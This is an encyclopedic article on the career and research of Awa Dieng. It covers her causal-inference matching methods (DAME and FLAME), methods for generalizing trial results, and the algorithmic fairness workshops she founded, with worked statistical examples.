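# Awa Dieng: career and research, from causal inference at Duke to Google DeepMind

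## Education and career up to Google DeepMind

Awa Dieng is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. She studies whether models used to help make decisions about people are fair, and whether they still work for people unlike those in their training data. Much of her work relies on causal inference, which estimates what an action or treatment changes, as opposed to what merely occurs alongside it. She first worked on methods for estimating treatment effects, then founded a series of workshops on algorithmic fairness, and has since co-written several studies of medical AI, some about health care in Africa. Her papers have between five and thirty authors.

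The fullest account of Dieng's path is *How Awa Dieng found her passion for machine learning* (Reeve, 2020), an interview that a manager of Google's residency programme published on 1 October 2020. It was partly a recruiting notice and gives few dates and no degree, but Dieng gives the account herself.

### From applied mathematics to Google's Ghana office

Dieng grew up in Kaolack, Senegal. After high school she received a government scholarship to study in France, where she took mathematics, physics and computer science. She became interested in AI while specialising in applied mathematics. Her first research experience, though, was an internship at Cornell University with NANOGrav, the North American Nanohertz Observatory for Gravitational Waves, a collaboration that looks for very low-frequency gravitational waves by timing the radio pulses of distant neutron stars. She then did machine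 learning research at Duke University. She told Reeve that she applied to the Google AI Residency because she wanted to see an industry laboratory as well as an academic one.

Google created the residency in 2015 as the Google Brain Residency, named after its deep learning research team, and described it as a 12-month research training role. Residents worked alongside established scientists in a team of their choice. Applicants did not need a doctorate. According to a copy of the call on the technology site ICTworks, the ideal candidate had a bachelor's degree, a master's, a PhD or equivalent experience in a technical field. The call also offered places in Accra, Ghana, among other cities. The Accra site was still fairly new, as Google had announced a research centre there only in June 2018, citing the growth of African computer science meetings such as the Deep Learning Indaba (Google, 2018).

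Dieng applied through Google's careers website, had a research interview and a conventional coding interview, and joined the Brain team in the Ghana office. Her start date is not public. In October 2020 she spoke of what she had learned "in the past months", and the programme lasted a year, so she probably started between late 2019 and mid-2020.

Residents had considerable freedom to choose their research topics, and Dieng chose the intersection of machine learning and causality. She argued in the interview that the spread of machine learning had exposed problems of bias, reliability and transparency. She said these problems matter most when a system makes consequential decisions about people, and that a causal perspective can address them. In 2020 this was more a research plan than a result, but her later work on fairness follows it closely.

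### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

She stayed at Google after the residency year. In an August 2022 call for papers for one of her workshops, Dieng (2022) gave her affiliation as "Google Brain, Mila". In the call she did not explain her connection to Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal. The report on the same workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy (AFCP) 2022* (Dieng, Rateike and colleagues, 2023), lists her only under "Google Research, Brain team". It lists one of her co-editors, Jessica Schrouff, under DeepMind, which was still a separate organisation at the time of the workshop.

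In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, became head of the combined laboratory.

Dieng describes herself as a researcher at Google DeepMind, "previously Google Brain". The latest news she lists alongside this description is from 2024, so it is good evidence for that year and weaker evidence for late 2026. The change of name may only reflect Google Brain's merger with DeepMind. Her Google profile page, *Awa Dieng*, still has the older title, "Research Associate on the Google Brain team", above a list of publications that runs to 2024. The title is out of date, because by then the Brain team had not existed under that name for about a year. No public source gives a date for her move from resident to research associate.

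Awa Dieng is easily confused with Adji Bousso Dieng, another machine learning researcher from Senegal. Adji Bousso Dieng is an assistant professor at Princeton with a 2020 doctorate from Columbia, according to her Princeton page, *Adji Bousso Dieng*, and has also worked at Google, specifically Google DeepMind according to TIME.

### Did Dieng take a degree at Duke?

Nothing public shows that she did. The firmest evidence of her time there is a paper on estimating treatment effects by comparing similar people, Dieng, Liu and colleagues (2019), *Interpretable Almost-Exact Matching for Causal Inference*. Her co-authors were Yameng Liu and three Duke professors: the computer scientists Sudeepa Roy and Cynthia Rudin, and the statistician Alexander Volfovsky. The team first posted another version in June 2018, Liu, Dieng and colleagues (2018), *Interpretable Almost Matching Exactly for Causal Inference*.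 That version lists Liu first and has a footnote reading "Equal contribution from all authors", so the order of names is a poor guide to who did what. It also gives a Duke email address for Dieng, which places her there in about 2018 or 2019.

Co-authoring the paper with the three professors doesn't establish that one of them supervised Dieng or that she was enrolled for a degree, since professors also write papers with research staff and visitors. Duke's online catalogue of its scholars' work has an entry for Dieng and colleagues, but it only records the paper.

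The kind of document that would settle the matter does exist for other people in the same circle. The title page of a Duke master's thesis, Morucci (2021), *An Investigation into the Bias and Variance of Almost Matching Exactly Methods*, names the degree, the department and Volfovsky as advisor. Web searches turn up no thesis, CV or list of advisees that does the same for Dieng. (A web search is not a search of Duke's thesis archive, which might hold more.)

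The website of the three professors' group, the Almost Matching Exactly Lab, does not include Dieng in its lists of graduate students, undergraduates and alumni. This is very weak evidence that she was never a student there, because the lists also omit Liu, who co-wrote both the paper with Dieng and its predecessor, *FLAME* (2017), by Wang and colleagues.

The remaining evidence is Dieng's own description of her work as machine learning research "in an academic setting at Duke University". Her later positions don't show whether she had a doctorate, because the residency was open to people without one.

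### Talks and professional service

In the summer of 2022, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley, invited Dieng to its programme on interpretable machine learning. She led a reading group there on causal explainability, the attempt to explain a model's output by its causes. The same year, she was program chair of the Montreal AI Symposium, a one-day meeting of academic and industrial researchers at Mila on 17 September. Its theme was responsible AI, according to *Montreal AI Symposium 2022* (2022), a notice from ServiceNow, a sponsor.

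She has also announced an invited talk at a symposium on causation, complexity, cognition and representation for responsible AI. This may well be the closed virtual working group that the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, held on the same themes, but the institute's public notice lists only the organisers.

In September 2024, Dieng gave a session in Dakar on the first day of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting of the African machine learning community. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2024* (2024) lists it as a 90-minute tutorial, "Trustworthy ML", with her as the only speaker.

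### Causal effects and confounders

Dieng's research depends on a few ideas from statistics, and a made-up medical example is enough to introduce most of them.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new drug helps patients recover. The drug's causal effect on one patient is the difference between how that patient would fare with the drug and how the same patient would fare without it. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes and write them $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, so the effect is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Only one of the two can be observed for any patient. When a patient takes the drug, the hospital observes only $Y(1)$ and has to estimate $Y(0)$ from other patients.

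The difficulty lies in choosing those other patients. Say that doctors give the drug mostly to people who are very ill, and that the records of 200 patients look like this:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

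The drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the severely ill and by the same amount among the mildly ill. Yet the bottom row makes it look harmful, because patients who took it had a recovery rate 14 points lower overall. Severity is a confounder here, a factor that affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare, and so distorts a simple comparison.

The distortion has an exact size. Write $T = 1$ for patients who took the drug and $T = 0$ for those who did not. Then

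$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T=1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0]\big).$$

The left side is the naive comparison, minus 14 points. The first term on the right is the drug's average effect on the people who took it, plus 10. The bracket is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had taken the drug. If the groups differ only in severity, 48% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug (40% of the 80 severe cases and 80% of the 20 mild ones), compared with 72% of the untreated, so the gap is minus 24. Adding the two terms gives the misleading minus 14.

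Comparing similar patients, row by row, removes the bracket only under certain assumptions. Liu and colleagues make two standard ones throughout their paper. The first, ignorability, is that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the drug is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The second, known as SUTVA, is that one patient's treatment doesn't change another patient's result and that "the drug" is the same thing for everyone who takes it. Ignorability is more worrying in most medical data because the records alone can't confirm it. If the doctors also considered how frail a patient looked and nobody recorded it, the comparison within each row could be wrong too.

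A randomized trial avoids the problem by assigning the drug at random, so that severe and mild cases, and frail and robust patients, are split about equally between the two groups. But a trial may cover only a limited population, as Bénédicte Colnet, Dieng and seven others write in a review abstract on Dieng's Google profile. They add that large sets of ordinary records often represent the people of interest better but can mix the treatment's effect with that of confounders.

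### Group fairness

A bank may use a model to decide which loan applications to approve. *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability* (Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues, 2020) lists lending, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis among the areas where such models had come into wide use. Many models were found to be biased against certain demographic groups, and researchers at first responded with statistical measures of fairness. A group fairness measure is a statistic, such as an error rate, that researchers compare across demographic groups to judge whether a model treats them alike.

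A model can look fair or unfair depending on which statistic is used to compare groups. For example, a lending model might assess 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would. It approves 72 of the 80 good payers and 4 of the 20 would-be defaulters in group A, and 35 of the 50 good payers and 10 of the 50 would-be defaulters in group B. The approval rate is 76% for group A and 45% for group B, which looks bad for group B. The model also wrongly refuses 30% of the good payers in group B, against 10% in group A. But it treats the groups alike when measured by the share of would-be defaulters it wrongly approves, which is 20% in each.

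The bank also can't easily fix all of these at once. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the share of good payers the model approves, and $f$ the share of would-be defaulters it approves. The group's approval rate is then $tp + f(1-p)$. If the bank improves the model so that $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 20% in both groups, group A's approval rate stays at 76% and group B's rises only to 55%, because $p$ still differs. When both groups have the same $t$ and the same $f$, their approval rates can match only if they repay equally often or if $t = f$, which would mean the model's decisions don't separate good payers from defaulters at all.

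This example also has a missing potential outcome. The bank can get its approval rates from its records, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate how many good payers it turned away. And an approval gap, like the bottom row of the hospital's table, only compares averages. It would be the same whether the model penalises people for belonging to group B or relies on income, which is lower among applicants in group B.

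## Methods for estimating cause and effect

The hospital in the example above could compare patients row by row because its table had one confounder with two values. Real medical records contain many more variables. With 20 yes/no characteristics, there are $2^{20}$ possible kinds of patient, just over a million, so in a hospital with a few thousand patients, most treated patients will have no untreated counterpart who matches them on all 20. Dieng's paper with her Duke co-authors is about which characteristics to leave out of the match when that happens.

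Matching estimates a treatment's effect by comparing treated people with similar untreated people, known as controls. Researchers often judge similarity by the propensity score, the probability of getting the treatment, estimated from a person's recorded characteristics, or covariates. But two people with the same score can differ on covariates that matter, so Liu and colleagues argue that researchers can't use such matches to estimate the effect on a particular kind of patient.

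Another way is to pick the control who differs from the treated person on the fewest covariates, a count called the Hamming distance. But this gives hair colour as much weight as blood pressure. *FLAME*, the group's earlier paper, includes a short proof that adding enough irrelevant covariates to a dataset can make any pairing look close.

### Almost-exact matching

Dieng and colleagues instead give each covariate $j$ a weight $w_j \geq 0$ for how much it matters to the outcome. The weighted Hamming distance between two people is the total weight of the covariates on which they differ. For each treated person $t$, the goal is to find the nearest control. This is the same as finding the set of covariates with the greatest total weight on which some control agrees with $t$ exactly:

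$$\theta^{*} \in \underset{\theta \in \{0,1\}^p}{\arg\max}\; \theta^\top w \quad \text{such that} \quad x_\ell \circ \theta = x_t \circ \theta \ \text{ for some control } \ell.$$

Here $p$ is the number of covariates, $x_t$ lists person $t$'s covariate values, and $\theta$ is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each covariate that must match. The product $\theta^\top w$ is the total weight of those covariates. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets the other covariates to zero, so the constraint only requires $t$ and $\ell$ to agree on the covariates marked with a one.

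Suppose three yes/no covariates have weights 5, 3 and 1, and a treated patient has the values (1, 0, 1). Control A has (1, 0, 0) and agrees with the patient on the first two covariates, which have a total weight of 8. Control B has (0, 0, 1) and agrees on the last two, which have a total weight of 4, so A is the match. An unweighted count would give a tie, because each control differs from the patient on one covariate.

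Everyone who shares a patient's values on the first two covariates forms a matched group. The estimated effect for people with those values is the average outcome of the group's treated members minus the average outcome of its controls. A control can belong to several groups.

### How the algorithm works

There are two obvious ways to solve this problem for everyone, and both are slow. In a dataset of a million people, half of them treated, comparing each treated person with each control takes 250 billion comparisons. The alternative is to go through all $2^p$ subsets of the covariates. The team's algorithm, Dynamic Almost Matching Exactly (DAME), goes through subsets too, but in an order that usually lets it finish long before the end:

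1. Set aside part of the data and use it to learn how well each covariate predicts the outcome. With a linear model, the weight can be the absolute size of the covariate's coefficient.
2. In the rest of the data, group people who agree on every covariate. Keep the groups that contain at least one treated person and one control.
3. From a list of candidate sets of covariates to drop, which at first holds each covariate on its own, pick the set whose removal leaves the most weight. Group people again on the covariates that remain, and record a match for anyone who didn't have one.
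4. Add to the list any larger set whose smaller subsets have all had their turn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every treated person has a match or the remaining weight is too low for a good one.

Step 1 uses separate data because using people's own outcomes to choose their matches could bias the estimates. Gupta, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) explain this in *dame-flame*, a paper on software for the method.

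Step 4 relies on a property called downward closure. Since no weight is negative, dropping another covariate cannot increase the weight that remains, so the algorithm need not consider dropping covariates 1, 2 and 3 together until it has tried dropping each pair. Data-mining programs use the same property to find items that often occur together.

In the example, matching on all three covariates fails, and dropping the third one gives A. If A were not in the data, the search would take a little longer:

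| Round | Covariates dropped | Weight remaining | Does B match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 | no |
| 2 | third | 8 | no |
| 3 | second | 6 | no |
| 4 | second and third | 5 | no |
| 5 | first | 4 | yes |

The algorithm never reaches the other three subsets, which would leave weights of 3, 1 and 0. Stopping early saves more computation when there are more covariates, but only if patients are matched early. A single patient without a good match could make DAME try nearly every subset, which is a practical reason for the stopping rule in step 5.

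Fixed weights also ignore overlap between covariates. If blood pressure and heart rate carry much of the same information, losing one costs little, but losing both may cost a lot. The general version of the method therefore scores whole sets of covariates by how well they predict outcomes in the held-out data:

$$\widehat{PE}(\theta) = \min_{f} \sum_{i \in \text{training}} \big(f(x_i \circ \theta,\, T_i) - Y_i\big)^2.$$

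In each round it drops the candidate set whose removal leaves this prediction error lowest. For $f$, Liu and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and fitted it separately to treated people and controls. They suggest stopping when the error is perhaps 5% above its level with all covariates.

FLAME, DAME's predecessor, learns from held-out data in the same way but permanently drops one covariate at a time. Once it has dropped smoking and then age, it can't match a patient on smoking but not age, whereas DAME can. FLAME therefore needs at most one round per covariate, and it can handle millions of people. When choosing which covariate to drop, it also accounts for how many of the remaining treated people and controls each choice would match, so that it doesn't use up one group before the other.

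### Results on simulated data

Liu and colleagues tested DAME on artificial data whose true effects they knew. One test had 15,000 treated people and 15,000 controls, with five covariates that affected the outcome and ten that didn't. Each irrelevant covariate was present in about 90% of the treated people and 10% of the controls. DAME matched everyone without dropping an important covariate. FLAME's estimates were also perfect until it began to drop important covariates. Propensity score matching did poorly, as did Causal Forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees.

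This test especially disadvantages propensity score methods, because only the irrelevant covariates predicted treatment. It is a weaker test of whether DAME removes confounding, because the five important covariates had the same distribution in both groups and so were not confounders.

In another test, some covariates mattered much more than others, and controls outnumbered the 2,000 treated people by up to 20 to 1. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effects, so lower is better. Mahalanobis matching picks the nearest control using a standard distance measure that accounts for correlations between covariates.

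| Number of controls | DAME | FLAME | Mahalanobis matching | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 26.04 | 246.08 |
| 20,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 48.65 | 304.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 64.80 | 278.87 |

Most of DAME's gain over the older methods seems to come from learning which covariates matter, and FLAME does this too. FLAME's errors were only 6% to 12% higher than DAME's, even though its matches were much looser. It matched about 25% of people on all but two covariates, compared with about 84% for DAME. Presumably most of the covariates it dropped hardly affected the outcome.

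DAME had a bigger advantage when data were missing. With 5% of values missing at random among 2,000 people, it could match each person on the available values, and its error was 9.60, compared with 17.81 for FLAME. Filling in the missing values with statistical estimates raised the errors to 260.54 for DAME and 338.60 for FLAME. The team's explanation is that both methods then matched more people by dropping more covariates, which increased the bias.

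The team designed all of these simulations, and none of them left out a confounder altogether. The simulations are good evidence that DAME finds close matches on the covariates it is given.

### Breaking the Cycle

The paper's real-data example is Breaking the Cycle, a US programme that screened people soon after arrest and put them through a supervised drug intervention. The question was whether the programme reduced later arrests for non-drug offences. The data covered just over 380 people in Alabama, Florida and Washington, with similar defendants from before the programme began as controls. The ten covariates included whether the person had a car and whether they had recently had serious depression or anxiety.

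DAME first found exact matches on all ten covariates for 287 people, or 75% of the sample. It then matched 15 more by ignoring only whether they had trouble getting along with their father, 9 by ignoring only the car covariate, and 24 by ignoring only recent depression or anxiety. FLAME also dropped the question about fathers first, but by its ninth round it had dropped nine of the ten covariates and was matching the last few people only on whether they lived with someone who used non-prescription drugs.

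DAME's estimates suggest that the programme had little or no effect on most people and protected some from future arrest. Because the true effects were unknown, the team compared these estimates with the predictions of a support vector machine, a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The two methods clearly disagreed on only two of the exactly matched groups. Liu and colleagues note that some matched groups were very small, which makes the estimates for those groups noisy.

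This is weak evidence about the programme. The ten covariates don't include age or criminal record, both of which probably affect the chance of another arrest, and policing may have changed between the two periods. The 75% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because most people fell into a few large groups with common combinations of answers.

### Unmeasured confounders and continuous data

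Missing covariates are the most serious problem for any method of this kind. Like the row-by-row comparison in the hospital example, DAME and FLAME can estimate an effect incorrectly if the data leave out a confounder, even when people match exactly on everything else.

*Interpretable Almost Matching Exactly with Instrumental Variables* adapts the match-and-drop procedure to data with an "instrument", something that affects who gets the treatment but has no other influence on the outcome. Distance to the nearest clinic that offers a drug is a typical candidate. The approach swaps one assumption for another, because the data can't fully confirm that distance affects health only through the drug.

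DAME also needs categorical covariates, because two people almost never have exactly the same income or blood pressure. Researchers can sort such values into bins, but the results then depend on where one bin ends and the next begins. Gupta and colleagues advise users to bin continuous covariates only in ways that are meaningful for the problem. *Adaptive Hyper-box Matching for Interpretable Individualized Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) describes a more automatic method that learns the bins from separate training data. Liu and colleagues also mention MALTS, which learns its own distance measure and which researchers have combined with DAME and FLAME for data with both categorical and continuous covariates.

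The two algorithms now share a Python package, which Gupta and colleagues described in July 2025, and there is a companion package for the statistical language R. Users can run DAME, FLAME or a hybrid in which FLAME quickly discards the unimportant covariates and DAME then handles the rest. Dieng is not among the software paper's twelve authors, who include Roy, Rudin and Volfovsky.

### Carrying a trial's result over to other people

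*Causal Inference Methods for Combining Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to supplement randomized trials, whose populations are limited, with ordinary records. Dieng is the fourth of its nine authors. The team first posted the paper in November 2020. The published version lists Dieng as a research associate at Google DeepMind in Montreal, so she seems to have kept that title after the merger with Google Brain.

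Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger patients and 2 points in older ones. If 80% of the people in a trial are young, the average effect in the trial will be 8.4 points. In a country where only 30% of patients are young, the average effect is 4.4 points. The trial's result is correct for its participants but too high for that country, because the trial has a larger share of young patients.

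The remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people the trial has too few of. Here each young participant gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each older one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which brings the average down to 4.4. With many covariates, researchers can't read the weights off a table like this. They pool the $n$ trial participants with a sample of $m$ people from the target population and estimate $\alpha(x)$, the odds that someone with covariates $x$ in the pooled data comes from the trial. Inverse probability of sampling weighting then estimates the effect in the target population as

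$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n}{m\,\hat\alpha(X_i)}\; Y_i \left(\frac{T_i}{e(X_i)} - \frac{1-T_i}{1-e(X_i)}\right).$$

The sum runs over the trial participants. The fraction in front of $Y_i$ is the participant's weight, and $e(X_i)$ is the probability that the trial gave that participant the drug, usually one half. When that probability is one half, the bracket is 2 for people who took the drug and −2 for those who didn't, so the formula is a weighted comparison of the two groups. It requires only people's covariates from the target population.

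Colnet and colleagues set out four assumptions behind this formula:

- Each participant's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment that person got.
- The trial assigned the treatment at random, at least among people with the same covariates.
- Among people with the same covariates, the average effect is the same in the trial as in the target population.
- Everyone in the target population had some chance of being in the trial.

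A well-run trial satisfies the first two. The third fails if some unrecorded characteristic changes the drug's effect and is more common in one population than in the other. This is a real risk because trials and registries often record different covariates, and researchers tend to use only those recorded in both. The fourth fails when a trial excludes a class of patients. In that case, the review suggests narrowing the target population, for example to patients who would have been eligible for the trial.

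Even when all four hold, the estimate of $\alpha$ has to be right, and a few people with very large weights can make the result unstable. An alternative is to model outcomes in the trial and average the model's predictions over the target population. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and are accurate in large samples if either model is correct.

The team compared these methods in 100 simulated datasets with a true effect of 27.4 in the target population. The trial data alone gave an average estimate of 14.24. When the models were correct, every method's estimates were centred on the true value, but the weighting estimates varied the most. When one of the two models was wrong, the method that relied on it became biased, but the standard doubly robust method did not. When both were wrong, only two methods based on calibration, which weights the trial data so that its covariate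 averages match those of the target population, still performed well.

When ordinary records include treatments and outcomes, researchers can also check whether an analysis of them reproduces what a trial has already found. Matching alone does not provide this check. The review's example is a COVID-19 vaccine study that used earlier trial results this way to look for confounding.

### Tranexamic acid after head injuries

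The review's example with real data concerns tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding, in patients with traumatic brain injury. The CRASH-3 trial of the drug recruited 9,202 adults at 175 hospitals in 29 countries. Among those treated within three hours, 18.5% of the tranexamic acid group died of the head injury within 28 days, against 19.8% of the placebo group. The risk ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02, so the trial did not show a clear benefit overall, but it did among patients with mild and moderate injuries.

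The observational data came from Traumabase, a registry of major trauma patients at 23 French centres, which included 8,270 brain injury cases. An earlier analysis of the registry alone adjusted for 17 confounders. Its doubly robust estimates showed no evidence that the drug affected deaths, while simpler weighting suggested it might do harm.

The team then used methods for generalizing the trial's result to patients like those in the French registry. These methods don't use data on which registry patients took the drug or which died, so confounding in the registry can't bias their estimates. They do depend on covariates recorded in both sources, and the trial recorded only six at the start: age, sex, time since injury, blood pressure, a score for level of consciousness and the reaction of the pupils.

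Missing data make the task harder. The trial had almost none, but the registry lacked up to 29% of the values for some variables that determine trial eligibility. The trial excluded people with major bleeding outside the skull, so the fourth assumption fails for any registry patient who had it.

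## The fairness workshops and the case for causal reasoning

In a 2020 interview with Reeve, Dieng described causality as a way of answering "what if" questions, but she did not argue for her claim that it can address machine learning's failures. The argument comes mostly from other researchers. Several of them, along with a critic of the argument, took part in the workshop Dieng opened ten weeks after the interview, on 12 December 2020.

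### Why group measures are not enough

A researcher needs only the model's predictions, the actual outcomes and each person's group to calculate a group fairness measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such measures "oblivious" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Two models with the same statistics on these three variables therefore get the same score, however those statistics arose.

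The same statistics can have very different causes, as with the approval gap in the earlier lending example. The usual real example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) report in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant, but admissions committees could have produced the same nine-point gap by marking women down.

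Adding the department to the data and comparing again works for Berkeley, but Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that this doesn't work in general. Even when the data include every recorded feature, two causal stories can produce exactly the same data although group has an objectionable influence on the prediction in only one of them. Their proof needs causal influences that cancel out exactly, which researchers often assume doesn't happen because it would be an unlikely coincidence. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that such cancellation arises naturally in predictors, since designers may tune them to produce it.

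The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If committees mark women down, the university should change how committees decide. If the cause is where women apply, it might instead add places in crowded departments or look at what steers women away from the others. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues give a harder case, in which a city predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so the records count many uncaught offenders elsewhere as innocent. Equalising the model's error rates wouldn't correct this, because the errors are measured against the same records.

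This is a good argument that someone has to supply information about causes from outside the data, but it doesn't show that anyone has that information.

### Counterfactual fairness in a loan decision

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction about a person would be the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, for every prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$,

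$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

$a$ is the person's actual group and $x$ is the rest of their record. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the person would get if their group were $a'$ and everything that depends on it changed too. The background factors $U$, which the group does not affect, stay the same. Both sides concern the same real person.

Suppose employers in a town favour group A. People in group A earn $40 + U$ thousand dollars a year and people in group B earn $30 + U$, where $U$ reflects skills and experience. It varies in the same way in both groups and is as likely to be positive as negative. A bank lends to anyone who earns at least 40. An applicant from group B earns 35, so the bank refuses. Checking this decision takes three steps:

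1. Work out the background factors from the record. Since $35 = 30 + U$, the applicant's $U$ is 5.
2. Set the group to A and keep $U$ at 5.
3. Recalculate. The applicant would have earned 45, and the bank would have approved the loan.

The bank's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it never uses the applicant's group. A rule that approves everyone with $U \geq 0$ is fair. It amounts to an income threshold of 40 for group A and 30 for group B, so the bank has to know an applicant's group to remove the group's influence.

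This may not be good for the applicant, however. If repayment depends on actual income, someone who earns 35 is a riskier borrower than someone who earns 45, whatever the reason for the difference. Silva, who proposed the original definition with three colleagues, raises this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and then ranking the rest by counterfactually fair scores. Public or charitable funds could bear some of the cost when a loan fails, but no definition of a fair prediction can settle who should pay for discrimination by employers.

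The definition also counts every route by which a person's group affects a prediction. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if there is no confounding, counterfactually fair admissions must have equal overall acceptance rates for men and women, yet the department figures had made that comparison look misleading. "Path-specific" versions of the definition avoid this requirement by allowing routes that the modeller considers fair, such as choice of department. Someone still has to judge whether that choice was free or itself a product of unfairness.

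### What the data cannot show

The loan example assumed that an applicant who earns 5 more than the group B average would also earn 5 more than the group A average. Suppose instead that employers steer the two groups into different kinds of job, and that skill at one kind is unrelated to skill at the other. Incomes in each group could be distributed exactly as before, so the bank's records would look the same. But the applicant from group B who earns 35 would have only an even chance of earning at least 40 in group A. The two-threshold rule approves this applicant but might reject the same person in the counterfactual, so it is no longer counterfactually fair.

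No experiment can tell these two towns apart, because nobody ever earns both incomes. It is the hospital's missing potential outcome again.

This matters for a dispute about whether the causal definition adds anything. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) reported that two simple algorithms did better than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. They also argued that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which only requires equal approval rates across groups. But the two-threshold rule approves half of each group in both towns, so it always satisfies demographic parity, yet it is counterfactually fair only in the first town. Silva uses essentially this kind of example in his reply, and also disputes Rosenblatt and Witter's main experiment.

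Silva seems to be right about the logic, but his reply is uncomfortable for the definition's defenders, because what sets the definition apart from demographic parity here is an assumption that no data can check. The original paper, in a passage that Silva quotes, calls such assumptions "in general unfalsifiable" and recommends treating them as provisional. Silva favours methods that calculate the range of counterfactual answers compatible with the data, instead of choosing one.

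### Can race or sex be a cause?

At the 2020 workshop, the philosopher Lily Hu gave a talk called "Does Causal Thinking About Discrimination Assume a Can Opener?" The title comes from a joke in which an economist stranded on an island with a can of food proposes to assume a can opener. According to the abstract in the programme by Dieng and colleagues, Hu argued that any method for measuring the causal effect of race includes a view of what race is and how it works in society. In her view, anyone who could draw the right causal diagram would already have answered the moral and political questions it was meant to help with.

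Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann make the case in more detail in their paper on sex and fair machine learning. A causal diagram of Berkeley admissions has one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission. The method assumes "modularity", meaning that a researcher can alter one arrow without changing the others or the meaning of the categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is impossible for sex, which they compare to being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate trait. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

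They also give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but isn't discriminating in the usual sense, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because of the social patterns that the diagram treats as separate "effects" of sex.

Silva briefly answers a related objection that race can't be a cause because it has many components and no single intervention could obviously change them all. He calls this objection a "zombie". His answer doesn't address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. They accept that one can imagine changing a feature of one person, but say the problem arises when researchers draw conclusions about the whole category.

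Kilbertus and colleagues propose the more practical approach of studying proxies, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. For example, an investigator can send a bank the same application under two names. However, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to treating the effect of perceived race as the effect of race itself.

The proxy test is still useful for showing that a bank treats names differently, but it can't show whether the bank should rely on income in a town where employers discriminate. To decide that, the bank must estimate what an applicant would have earned in another group, and Hu's objection applies most strongly to that estimate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do agree that researchers should state openly how they think society produces the data.

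### The workshops from 2020 to 2024

Dieng founded the series and has co-organised every edition. The first five were at NeurIPS and the sixth was at ICLR, both major machine learning conferences. For 2021 and 2022, the people listed below are her co-editors on the proceedings.

| Date | Theme | With Dieng |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2020 | Causality and interpretability | Jessica Schrouff, Matt Kusner, Golnoosh Farnadi, Fernando Diaz |
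| 13 December 2021 | Causality and robustness | Schrouff, Miriam Rateike, Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Farnadi |
| 2022 | Causality and privacy | Rateike, Schrouff and others |
| 2023 | Time | Rateike, Farnadi, Ferdinando Fioretto, Schrouff |
| 14 December 2024 | Metrics and evaluation | Rateike, Jamelle Watson-Daniels, Fioretto, Farnadi |
| 26 April 2026 | Alignment procedures and agentic systems | Zeyu Tang, Prakhar Ganesh, Rateike, Watson-Daniels, Farnadi, Schrouff, Sanmi Koyejo |

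In 2020 the organisers asked what causal definitions of fairness add to statistical ones and which interpretability tools help to detect bias. On interpretability, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg argued that simplifying an algorithm by giving it fewer features can make it both less accurate and less equitable. Silva talked about decisions rather than predictions. A decision changes the world, and what happens to one person may affect another, which violates the SUTVA assumption from the hospital example.

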